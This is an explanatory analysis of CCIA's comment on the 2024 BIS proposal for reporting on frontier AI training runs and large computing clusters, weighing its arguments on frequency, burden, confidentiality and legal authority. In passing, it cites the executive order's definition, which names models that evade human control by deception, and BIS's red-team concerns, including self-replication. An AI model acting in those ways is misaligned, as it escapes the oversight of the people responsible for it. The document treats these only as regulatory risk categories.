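# CCIA's comments on the 2024 BIS proposal for AI model and computing cluster reporting

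## What would the proposed rule have required?

The proposed rule would have required companies training very large AI models, or building very large computing clusters, to report to the US Commerce Department every quarter. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, filed a four-page comment on the proposal on 11 October 2024. CCIA accepted the rule's aim but asked for lighter, safer and more predictable reporting. The rule never took effect, and President Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

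The proposal came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys defence-related industry. BIS published it on 11 September 2024 in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal of rules and notices, and took comments for thirty days. It would have added a new section, 702.7, to title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, among the rules for BIS's industry surveys. (Anyone looking it up from CCIA's comment will go astray: CCIA cited page 62,421 of volume 89, and the proposal starts at page 73,612.)

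### Who CCIA spoke for

CCIA was founded in 1972. In the filing, it described itself as an international nonprofit that represents companies in the computer, internet, information technology and telecommunications industries and promotes open markets, open systems and open networks. In a footnote, it said its members employed nearly half a million people and had revenue of about a quarter of a trillion dollars a year. Those figures were probably out of date, because eleven days later CCIA gave the workforce as more than 1.6 million in the *Brief for Chamber of Progress, Computer & Communications Industry Association, and NetChoice* (2024), which supported Apple in an antitrust appeal.

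CCIA referred BIS to its website for its members' names. The best dated evidence of who they were is in court papers from the following weeks. CCIA and NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), a 28 October challenge to a Florida law on children's social media accounts, named Google and Meta as CCIA members. Four days later, NetChoice and CCIA's *Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) also named Pinterest and X Corp. Both lists include the words "among others", so a company they omit may still have been a member.

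Amazon, the largest cloud company, was probably a CCIA member in October 2024, but this is not certain. CCIA (2025) counted Amazon and Apple among its members in a lawsuit a year after the BIS filing, and CCIA's undated *Board of Directors & Executives* page lists an Amazon representative as vice chairman. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in these lists. OpenAI joined a different trade association in July 2024 (BSA, 2024), but that doesn't rule out CCIA membership.

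At least two CCIA members, Google and Meta, had an obvious stake in the rule. To show its members' standing in the field, CCIA's later comments to the Commerce Department on AI exports cited Google's work on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and Meta's PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks.

### Where the rule came from

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Section 4.2(a) required the Secretary of Commerce to impose two reporting duties. Companies that develop, or show an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models" would have to report to the government on an ongoing basis. Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a potential large-scale computing cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order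 also set technical conditions for which models and clusters count, and required Commerce to keep them up to date.

The order and the proposed rule both define a dual-use foundation model as one that learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and applies across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's examples include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A model with such abilities meets the definition even if it has safeguards against their use.

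BIS based the proposed rule on section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA). Section 705 lets the President obtain information from any person, by regulation, subpoena or otherwise, as needed to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. It also forbids publishing or disclosing that information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The President had delegated this authority to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS. Some commenters, though not CCIA, disputed that the authority covered recurring reports on AI.

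On 26 January 2024, before proposing the rule, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, Boak's *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024) reported that mandatory disclosure was about to begin. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". BIS called the January survey a "pilot survey" in its press release of 9 September, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The proposed rule would have made this reporting an ongoing requirement. Companies that had already answered the survey in full would have reported only additions, updates and changes.

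Buchanan's reason was public safety, but the reasons BIS gave in the Federal Register are mostly about the defence industry, as one would expect from an agency using a defence statute. BIS said that defence manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, missile launchers, satellites, radar and cybersecurity software, and that dual-use foundation models could make such products more capable. It therefore wanted to know how many American companies were building these models or had the hardware to do so, and whether the government should stimulate more development. It wanted to know how developers train and test their models because an unreliable model in military equipment can injure or kill people. It asked about cybersecurity because a hostile actor might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces depended on.

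BIS's remaining reason concerned what adversaries might do with the models themselves. Here it wanted the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, on four dangers:

- making biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use
- finding software vulnerabilities and building exploits for them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
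- self-replication.

The proposed reporting differs greatly from the usual BIS survey, which covers topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and research spending. Asking how many companies can build a given product would fit such a survey, but collecting test results on self-replicating software is closer to safety monitoring, even if it serves a defence purpose.

The rule would only have required reporting to the government. In its press release, BIS called the reported information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but section 702.7 contains no such standards. The rule would not have required developers to run any tests or given BIS the power to delay a training run or a release.

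### Who would have had to report

The duty fell on any "covered U.S. person": a citizen or permanent resident, anyone located in the United States, or any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. A university could qualify as easily as a company. Such a person had to notify BIS if it was carrying out, or planned within six months to carry out, either of two "applicable activities":

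- conducting a training run that uses more than 10^26 computational operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster whose machines are linked at more than 300 gigabits per second and whose theoretical maximum is above 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

An operation is a single arithmetic step, and BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two. The cluster figure excludes sparsity, a hardware shortcut that raises a chip's quoted speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. "Training" covers any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning after the main run.

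Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, and at 40 per cent of it the same job would take about 29 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, such a cluster would contain about 100,000 chips.

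Meeting either threshold alone would have triggered the reporting requirement. A developer with a cluster half the reportable size could still have crossed the training threshold by running it twice as long as a cluster of the reportable size. A cloud company could have had to notify BIS about a cluster even if it never trained its own models on it.

BIS's explanation of the rule differs slightly from its legal text. The explanation refers to a "dual-use foundation model training run", while section 702.7 refers to "any AI model training run". Read literally, section 702.7 would have required a developer to notify BIS based on the amount of computation alone, even if the model was harmless. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the executive order had set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which BIS left to a separate survey.

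When BIS published the proposal, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. Zero was plausible, since BIS noted that the training threshold was then higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The estimate counted companies already over a threshold, but the rule would also have covered companies planning to cross one within six months, so more companies than estimated might have had to file notices in the first round. BIS expected the number to grow as the technology advanced, but said future updates to the thresholds might limit the growth.

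### One training run, from first notice to last

Suppose the rule had been in force at the start of 2025 and a developer planned one training run above the threshold, from July to September that year.

The developer's first notice, due on 15 April, would have been a short email to BIS identifying every applicable activity planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, though the text sets no deadline for sending them. The developer would have had 30 calendar days after receiving the questions to answer all of them, so answers to questions received on 1 May would have been due on 31 May. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the developer would have had 14 calendar days to resubmit, and another 14 for each further round until BIS was satisfied. If BIS only wanted something clarified, the developer would have had seven calendar days to respond. The text mentions a right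 to ask for more time only for these clarifications.

The next notice would have been due on 15 July and would have covered plans up to 15 January 2026. The developer would have had to list the run again, though it was already under way, and BIS could have asked more questions. The developer would have reported the run once more on 15 October, because BIS wanted activity from the quarter just ended as well as plans. Paperwork from one quarter would have run close to the start of the next, so CCIA's request for yearly or half-yearly reports is understandable.

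After that, if it had no new plans, the developer only had to send BIS a brief email each quarter affirming that it had no applicable activities. It could stop after seven of these emails, sent from 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027. One summer's training run would have required 27 months of correspondence, most of it trivial. Any new run or cluster above the thresholds would have restarted the process.

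### What BIS would have asked

The questions were the heavy part. Under the proposal in the Federal Register they had to address four topics:

1. Current and planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect the training process.
2. Who owns and who holds the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to copy it), and how the company protects them.
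3. The results of relevant red-team tests, with a description of what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as fixes that improved the results.
4. Other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

The fourth topic is broad, and under the proposed text the questions "may not be limited to" the list. The proposal did not include a questionnaire. BIS would have sent instructions on form and content only after a company had given notice, so a company reporting for the first time would have known the general subjects but not the questions.

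All four topics concern models, which is odd because the executive order had asked for the location and total computing power of large clusters. Neither is on the list. A cloud company that built a cluster but trained no models would have had little to report under the first three topics, so BIS would have had to use the open-ended part of its mandate to get the facts it was ordered to collect. This may have been just loose drafting, but it made the rule least predictable for companies that owned clusters and developed no models.

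BIS invited comment on the whole proposal and said it was particularly interested in three matters. The first was the quarterly schedule, including any alternative that would still provide timely information. The second was how to collect and store the answers, which BIS called "extremely sensitive". The proposal promised to treat them as confidential under the DPA but described no security measures beyond that. The third was the thresholds. CCIA filed on the last day for comments and addressed the three matters in the same order. It put its remaining comments, mainly on how BIS should write and revise its questions, under the heading "Other".

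## What did CCIA ask BIS to change, and how well do its arguments hold up?

CCIA asked BIS to change how the reporting would work, and its requests vary in quality. In the best ones, CCIA identified places where BIS's legal text didn't match BIS's explanation of it, or left companies unsure what to count. The weakest is the request for yearly reports, which would have left BIS without advance notice for about half the year. CCIA argued most of its points in a sentence or two, without examples.

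### How often to report, and how fast to answer

CCIA asked BIS to require reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and to allow 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's follow-up questions. It argued that quarterly reporting was too heavy a burden, that BIS had not justified it, and that BIS would struggle to review so much material so quickly.

CCIA was right that BIS gave little justification for quarterly reporting. In the Federal Register, BIS wrote only that a quarterly schedule would give the government "timely information" and that a regular schedule would help companies plan, but a six-month schedule could also do both.

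Reports twice a year would also fit the rule's six-month look-ahead, since each notice would cover the time until the next. With one notice a year, on 15 April, BIS would have no advance notice of activity planned for the period from mid-October to the following April. A developer could start a run in November, finish it in February and report it two months later. BIS could have closed that gap by extending the look-ahead to twelve months, but CCIA did not propose this.

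Advance notice matters because it gives the government time to prepare. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that before a frontier training run, developers tell the public or trusted partners when it will start and end, how much computing power it will use, and what capabilities they expect. Most of this information is of little use to a government that receives it after the run.

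Even with twice-yearly notices, BIS could learn of a change in a developer's plans months later than under its own proposal. Suppose a developer decided in late April to start a large run in May. Its next notice would have been due on 15 July under BIS's schedule and on 15 October under a twice-yearly one. If BIS sent its questions at once, it would have had the answers by mid-August under its own proposal and by mid-December under CCIA's. With annual notices and 60 days to answer, BIS would have waited until the following June.

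BIS's schedule doesn't handle this case well either, since a cluster at the reporting threshold could finish such a run in about a month. Routine reports twice a year and a separate notice within days of a new decision would probably have served both sides better. BIS had invited alternatives, but CCIA offered only a slower version of the same schedule.

The request for 60 days makes sense only with less frequent reports. Under the quarterly schedule, answers to questions received on 1 May would have been due on 30 June, two weeks before the next notice. Companies might also have been able to get more time without the change. The survey regulations on BIS's website let anyone who receives a survey "or other request for information" ask for an extension, generally of up to two weeks, and ask again. Those regulations would presumably have applied to the new questions too, although BIS made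 this less clear by mentioning extensions in section 702.7 only for clarifications.

CCIA did not address the rule's shortest deadlines, which would have given companies 14 days to resubmit an incomplete notice or answer and seven days to clarify one. Even a company with 60 days for its first answers would have had only 14 to complete any that fell short. Companies are most likely to leave out the information they find hardest to collect, so the 14-day deadline may have been harder to meet than the first one.

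### The 5,000-hour estimate

BIS estimated that the new survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. CCIA divided this by 15 companies to get an average of 333 hours each, and wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work. That average is about 83 hours a quarter, or two weeks of one person's time.

CCIA was probably right that this estimate is too low. In those 83 hours, a company would have to answer detailed questions on all four of BIS's topics. Its lawyers and executives would also want to check the answers before submitting them, because wilfully failing to comply is a crime under the DPA.

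But CCIA offered no figure of its own, only "industry experience". The companies that had answered BIS's survey in January 2024 knew how long that took, and even a rough range from one or two of them would have been much more persuasive. CCIA also misreported BIS's estimate of the number of companies as 15, when BIS had written "between zero and 15". Using the top of the range gives the smallest average per company, which makes BIS's estimate of the hours look least plausible. With five companies, the same 5,000 hours would come to 1,000 hours each.

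It is also unclear how much a higher estimate would help CCIA's case. If the true burden were ten times BIS's estimate, each of 15 companies would spend about 3,300 hours a year on reporting, less than the work of two full-time employees. The large technology companies that BIS expected the rule to cover can afford that. Reporting would be more disruptive if it took time from the few people who run the safety tests and protect the model weights, but CCIA did not make that argument.

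Halving the number of reports might not halve the work, either, because a company has to collect its test results and details of its security measures however often it reports. Quarterly reporting is wasteful mainly when a company must repeat the same answers, which CCIA addressed in a separate request.

### Activities that had not changed

CCIA asked BIS to let a company that had already reported an activity, and had nothing new to add, affirm that the activity was continuing instead of filing a detailed report. This is one of CCIA's strongest requests, because BIS had already promised something very similar and then left it out of the rule.

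In the Federal Register preamble, which explains the proposed rule, BIS wrote that companies with no additions, updates or changes since their last report could make "a simple notification to that effect". The text of the proposed rule does not include this option. Section 702.7(a)(2)(v) lets a company send a short affirmation only if it has no applicable activities. A company in the middle of a nine-month training run has an applicable activity, so it would have had to notify BIS each quarter and answer all of the agency's questions, even if nothing had changed.

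BIS could not easily have fixed this by sending shorter questions, because under section 702.7(b)(2) they "must address" all four topics, from training activities to red-team results. Read literally, that rules out a one-line question asking whether anything is new.

CCIA described the problem slightly differently, worrying about a model or cluster that "remains in operation" after the first report. On a literal reading these are the easier cases, because the applicable activities are conducting a training run and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, which don't include using a finished model or continuing to own a cluster. But the executive order covered anyone who "possesses" a large cluster, and BIS used the same word in its preamble, so a cloud company could reasonably have wondered whether it had to keep reporting a cluster as long as it owned one. CCIA did not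 cite BIS's promise of a simple notification, which would have been its best evidence.

Adding one sentence to the rule would have solved most of this, but BIS would still have had to define what counts as a change. If a developer finishes a training run in March and discovers in May that the model can help someone build a weapon, stating that the model "continues in operation" should not be enough.

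### What counts as training

BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, and said this "includes but is not limited to" methods used in the main training run and in fine-tuning. CCIA found this open-ended definition unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that companies would not have to report, but did not suggest any itself.

Synthetic data illustrates the difficulty. A developer may use an existing model to generate billions of words of text and then train a new model on them. The existing model is not being trained while it generates the text, so the computing power used for this step seems to fall outside BIS's definition. But it contributes to the new model's capabilities, and a developer close to the threshold would need to know whether to count it.

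A list of exclusions would have answered such questions, but it could have dated quickly. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the main training run made up 90 to 99 per cent of all training computation when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers have since relied much more on synthetic data, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and further training in reasoning. According to Epoch AI, these can use a lot of computing power and improve models considerably, yet regulators often leave them uncounted. If BIS had excluded them in 2024 because they were small, it would have exempted a growing share of the work. It would have been safer to give worked examples of what does and does not count, which BIS could revise as methods changed, than to fix a list.

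### Keeping the answers secret

A company's full answers would have described how it guards its model weights and what dangerous abilities its testers had found. Together, such answers from every leading American developer would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. CCIA asked BIS to publish details of its information security, limit how much data it collects, provide a safer channel than email, and state explicitly that the reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can request federal records.

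The first request was reasonable, since BIS had described no security measures. But a regulation is a poor place for technical detail because it takes months to amend and attackers can read it. BIS could have named a recognised security standard in the rule and given the details to the companies privately.

CCIA asked for stricter limits on data collection than existing law provided. BIS's regulations already forbid it to send a survey before settling the scope and purpose, or to ask for data it can get from another authoritative source. These limits stop BIS from collecting the same information twice, but they do little to narrow a question about "other information" on safety and national security.

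CCIA's complaint about email was partly mistaken. BIS specified email for the quarterly notices and the affirmations, but left the format of the detailed answers to later instructions. BIS normally conducts its surveys through an electronic system, so it might well have collected the most sensitive material that way. Still, a notice alone would reveal that a company planned a very large training run or a new cluster within six months, which competitors would like to know.

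BIS could not have granted CCIA's request about FOIA in the form CCIA wanted. Congress wrote the exemptions into FOIA, and an agency cannot add to them by regulation. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws*, describes the exemptions as part of the balance Congress struck between disclosure and secrecy. An agency can only state that it believes an existing exemption applies.

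Two exemptions probably did. Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute protects from disclosure. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, that statute must leave the agency no discretion over withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of matters to be withheld. According to a newer edition of the guide, a statute passed after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 by name, but this requirement doesn't apply to the DPA's confidentiality clause, which is much older.

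That clause is section 705(d), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It protects information obtained under section 705 if the President deems it confidential or the company that supplied it asks for confidential treatment. There is an exception for national defence, which the head of BIS now decides on. Because the exception lets the government choose to release the information, section 705(d) may fail the "no discretion" test. It seems more likely to pass the other test, since it covers a particular type of information and sets a criterion for releasing it.

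The Commerce Department relied on section 705(d) four times in fiscal year 2025 to withhold records under Exemption 3, according to the Justice Department's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*. No court seems to have approved the practice. The Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) includes a different part of the DPA, on reviews of foreign investment, but not section 705(d). Commerce's own list, *Exemption 3 Statutes*, also omits it. A cautious company lawyer would have noticed this, so CCIA had some reason to want a clear statement.

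Exemption 4 also protected companies, because it covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government gets from outside sources. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Most of the information BIS planned to request would probably qualify.

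An explicit sentence about confidentiality in the rule could still have been useful, for a reason CCIA did not give. Section 702.3 of BIS's existing regulations treats everything submitted "in response to a survey" as confidential. A company would send its quarterly notice before BIS had asked it anything, so the notice isn't obviously a response to a survey. BIS wrote in the preamble that section 702.3 would protect all information submitted under the rule, but again did not put this in the rule. Until it did, companies could have protected themselves by asking for confidential treatment in every email, which is enough under section 705(d).

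### How to count operations

CCIA asked BIS for consistent guidance on measuring computing power. It pointed to principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google and three other AI developers founded in 2023. CCIA made this request in only one sentence, but the measurement method can determine whether a company has to report.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* accepts two methods of counting the operations in a training run. A developer can calculate the number from the model's design, or multiply the time its chips were in use by their peak speed. The second method overstates the total, because chips rarely run at their peak. Suppose a run used 6 × 10^25 operations and the chips averaged 40 per cent of their peak speed. The first method gives 6 × 10^25, below the reporting threshold of 10^26, while the second gives 1.5 × 10^26, above it. The Forum prefers the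 first method where precision matters and suggests the second for an initial check.

Its other main principles are:

- An operation counts the same whatever the precision of the numbers.
- Operations that a developer repeats only to save memory do not count.
- Versions of a model that the developer discards do not count.
- If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer reports only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months.

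The first principle fits BIS's text, but the others would have reduced what companies had to report. Repeating operations to save memory can add about a third to a run's total, and section 702.7 refers simply to the operations a run uses. A developer that spent 1.2 × 10^26 operations on a model and then abandoned it would have had to report the run under BIS's wording, but those operations would not count under the Forum's principles. BIS had reason to want to know about them, since a thief can still steal an abandoned model's weights. The last principle is about how often to report, and it matches CCIA's preference for reports every six months. BIS could have used the Forum's method of counting operations without accepting all of its exclusions.

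The brief covers only training, so it would not have helped a company decide whether its cluster was large enough to report. The cluster threshold, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second without sparsity, names no number format. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia gives speeds for its H100 chip that include sparsity, and a footnote in an earlier data sheet from Nvidia (2024) explains that the speeds are half as high without it. The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold therefore depends on the format:

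| Number format | Quoted speed, with sparsity (trillion operations per second) | Speed without sparsity | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,979 | about 990 | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | about 50,500 |

A company with 60,000 H100s would be well under the threshold by the first row and over it by the second. The words "theoretical maximum" suggest using the faster format if developers can train models in it, and H100s do support 8-bit training. But a company that mostly trained in 16-bit could have argued in good faith for the 16-bit figure. BIS could have settled this by naming a format. CCIA was right to ask for guidance, though the document it recommended doesn't answer this question.

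### Who would write the questions

Finally, CCIA asked BIS to keep its questionnaire predictable and limited to "essential data points", but flexible enough to keep up with new tests and threats. It also wanted time for consultation before BIS changed the process.

CCIA described this consultation in two ways. In its summary, it asked BIS to develop the questionnaire through "an open consultation", but in its detailed comments it asked for "close consultation with industry", especially with the companies likely to have to report. An open consultation would let academics, security researchers and the public comment, whereas close consultation with industry would give the companies answering the questions a special role in writing them.

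Involving the companies makes sense because they know what tests they run and what records they keep, and a badly worded question could waste weeks of work and produce useless answers. But they also have an interest in narrow questions, particularly about dangerous abilities they would rather not look for. BIS's normal procedure provides a limited check from outside the industry. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2015) that it and the White House budget office review every survey before it goes out, partly to make sure it collects only what the study needs.

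CCIA also didn't say how long a consultation should last or whether BIS could skip it in an emergency. If testers found a new kind of dangerous behaviour, BIS might want to ask every developer about it within weeks. BIS could have published its standard questions in draft for public comment and kept the right to add urgent ones. That would have met the request in CCIA's summary, but it wouldn't have given industry the special role that CCIA's detailed comments asked for.

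## Did CCIA dispute BIS's legal authority, and where did other commenters stand?

CCIA did not dispute BIS's legal authority. It wrote that it "understands and appreciates" BIS's efforts to keep dual-use foundation models safe and reliable "pursuant to E.O. 14110", and it offered its comments in support of those efforts. It also welcomed BIS's promise to keep the answers confidential under section 705 of the DPA, which BIS also cited as its authority to ask the questions.

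That is not the same as saying that the DPA authorised the rule. But CCIA had a practical reason not to argue that it didn't, because a company that denied that section 705 covered these reports would have weakened its own claim to confidentiality under that section.

CCIA seems to have made no other public statement questioning this use of the DPA. On the day Biden signed the order, CCIA (2023) highlighted the order's provisions on copyright and patents. In March 2026, CCIA and three other associations supported the AI developer Anthropic in a lawsuit against the Department of War, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Industry Trade Associations (2026) argued that the department had bypassed procedures set by Congress, so CCIA is willing to contest executive power over AI companies in court. But that case concerned procurement law, and the brief's table of authorities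 does not include the DPA. Three months later, CCIA (2026) praised President Trump's commitment to a "voluntary framework" for evaluating frontier models. CCIA may well prefer voluntary arrangements without thinking that mandatory ones are unlawful.

### The case against BIS's authority

The legal objection came mainly from Republicans in Congress and from free-market groups. At a U.S. House hearing, a member asked what the reporting had "to do with defense production" and added that if AI was an emergency, "it is not a temporary one". In testimony to the House in March 2024, Chilson (2024), of the Abundance Institute, accepted that the president could order many of the information-gathering efforts in Executive Order 14110, but discussed the reporting duties under the heading "Misuse of the Defense Production Act".

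Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, took the objection to BIS and asked it to withdraw the rule. In a summary of its 7 October comment, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) argued that the DPA is an emergency law from the Korean War, that AI is not the kind of emergency that would justify using it, and that the reporting would be "ongoing and indefinite". It also complained that the Biden administration had already used the DPA for purposes unrelated to defence. In March, two of its staff had told a House subcommittee that the act lacked checks and balances (Schmidt and Kimbrell, 2024, *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*), which is a better argument for amending the DPA than for reading it narrowly.

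Mehra (2025) made a fuller version of the case after the comment period in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Mehra conceded that section 705 is broad, letting the president collect whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". But the information has to serve "the enforcement or administration" of the DPA, and Mehra read the act as a means of securing supplies needed for national defence. Presidents had used it to expand mining, build the Trans-Alaska pipeline and speed up vaccine production. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra thought the reports would mainly help the government design future regulation.

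Mehra relied on two court decisions. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Clinton issued under a similarly broad procurement statute, and looked for a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the statute's purposes. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court said that under the major questions doctrine, courts should hesitate before concluding that Congress gave an agency a power of extraordinary economic or political significance.

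Neither decision gives strong grounds for challenging the BIS rule. Mehra's examples of aims unrelated to defence, such as preventing discrimination and labelling AI content, come from the executive order's general policy statements, whereas BIS justified its rule mostly by the armed forces' use of AI. The rule was also cheap. At $200 an hour, BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours comes to $1 million a year, and even ten times that would be small for a major question.

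Mehra also thought courts would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. If so, the government can require some reporting, and the dispute is about which questions it may ask.

### Bullock's reply to the critics

Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, had already argued the opposite for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. Bullock first argued from the wording that section 705 gives the president wide discretion, and that nothing in the DPA says a survey must end or that the act may only be used to increase defence production. Bullock quoted James Baker, a former federal judge who had studied the DPA as a tool for governing AI: "Section 705 is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong."

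Bullock then discussed the meaning of "national defense", which Congress has broadened in the DPA over the years to include homeland security, energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Under this definition, a model that can find and exploit flaws in power grid software matters to national defense even if the military never uses it.

Past use of the DPA supported the same reading. Presidents of both parties have used it for purposes far from military production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and stopping Chinese companies from buying American semiconductor firms. These examples show how broadly presidents have read the act as a whole, but they are less helpful than the statutory text because neither used section 705 to collect information.

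The critics' best point, which Bullock also explained, is that the government has mostly used section 705 for one-off assessments, in which it surveys an industry, writes a report and stops. BIS carried out one on AI in 1994. The proposed rule, by contrast, had no end date, and BIS could have changed its questions and its purposes as the technology developed. Unease about section 705 dates back to at least 1992, when President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the DPA but objected that using the section in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

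Novelty alone does not make a rule unlawful, and BIS probably had the better argument on the statutory text. Its case was weakest on the fourth topic, the open-ended "other information" about safety and reliability, where a sceptical judge might have asked what defence purpose each question served.

Some supporters also wanted a firmer legal basis. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed the rule but urged Congress to authorise the reporting explicitly. It also suggested that BIS mention critical infrastructure in its explanation, which would have connected the rule more clearly to the DPA's definition of national defence.

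Bullock expected no lawsuit for the time being. A challenger would probably have to be a company subject to the rule, and the leading AI developers that commented had not objected to mandatory reporting itself. They and their competitors had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. But a trade association can sometimes sue on its members' behalf, as CCIA did in Florida 17 days after filing its BIS comment, so CCIA's silence about BIS's authority gave Bullock's forecast some further support.

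Accepting the DPA as a basis for reporting carried a risk for developers. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that Hegseth was probably invoking a far more coercive part of the act than the one Biden had used. But Biden's use of the DPA still made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all.

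### Trade groups and AI developers

The comments closest to CCIA's came from two other business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and the Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024). FedScoop had named both among the associations that criticised the executive order when Biden signed it, but a year later neither disputed BIS's authority. SIIA said BIS's expertise in export controls was an important reason it was given the task.

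All three associations calculated the same 333 hours per company and called it too low. They also asked whether companies had to keep reporting clusters they had already reported, and raised FOIA. CCIA and SIIA both recommended the Frontier Model Forum's counting principles, in similar words. The three associations may have been passing on complaints from the same companies, so their agreement shouldn't count as three independent estimates of the burden.

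The Chamber said it had surveyed its members, though like CCIA it gave no alternative figure. It said reporting would take time from the staff who run the clusters, the teams that build and test models, the business units that forecast customers' demand for computing power, and the lawyers.

SIIA made some points that would have improved CCIA's comment. It explained that encrypting an email attachment and sending the password separately gives little protection once an attacker can read the inbox. It also asked BIS to collect only records "narrowly tailored" to the national defence concerns in the proposal, which would have answered part of the legal objection. CCIA asked for "essential data points" but did not say what they should be essential for. SIIA also discussed survey questions about benchmarks, pauses in development and outside evaluators. These probably came from BIS's January survey,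 since BIS had published no questionnaire with the rule.

According to Bullock's summary, Anthropic's requests closely matched CCIA's: reports twice a year, more time to answer, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, which resembles CCIA's request for a predictable questionnaire. But OpenAI also wanted BIS to use the answers solely to ensure and verify the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI". CCIA asked for no such limit. Its requests would have helped keep the reports from hackers, competitors and journalists, but would not have restricted how the government used them, for example to draft new regulations.

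### Groups that wanted more reporting

Several nonprofits that work on AI risk supported the rule and asked BIS to strengthen it. Besides the Center for AI Policy, they included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), Palisade Research, and the Future of Life Institute, whose comment was the work of Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*. They differed from industry most clearly on when companies should report:

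| Commenter | Regular reports | Extra notice between reports |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Once or twice a year | None proposed |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Once a year | None proposed |
| SIIA | Once or twice a year | None proposed |
| Anthropic, according to Bullock | Twice a year | None mentioned |
| MIRI | Quarterly | Promptly, for example within a week, for an unplanned training run |
| Chaudhry, for the Future of Life Institute | Quarterly | Within a week, for unforeseen model behaviour |
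| Palisade Research | Quarterly | Within five days, for major capability gains with imminent security implications |

MIRI considered anything less frequent than every six months insufficient, which ruled out CCIA's annual option but left room for a compromise on its twice-yearly one. MIRI also pointed out that extra notices would discourage developers from starting a risky training run just after filing a report, something any fixed schedule would otherwise allow.

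The nonprofits also wanted BIS to hear from people other than a company's official representatives. Chaudhry and Palisade Research asked for a channel for employees to report concerns directly, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed one for outside parties as well. Palisade Research also proposed quarterly interviews with staff. These proposals addressed a real weakness, because BIS would otherwise have depended largely on each company's own account of its tests. None of CCIA's requests would have helped BIS check that account.

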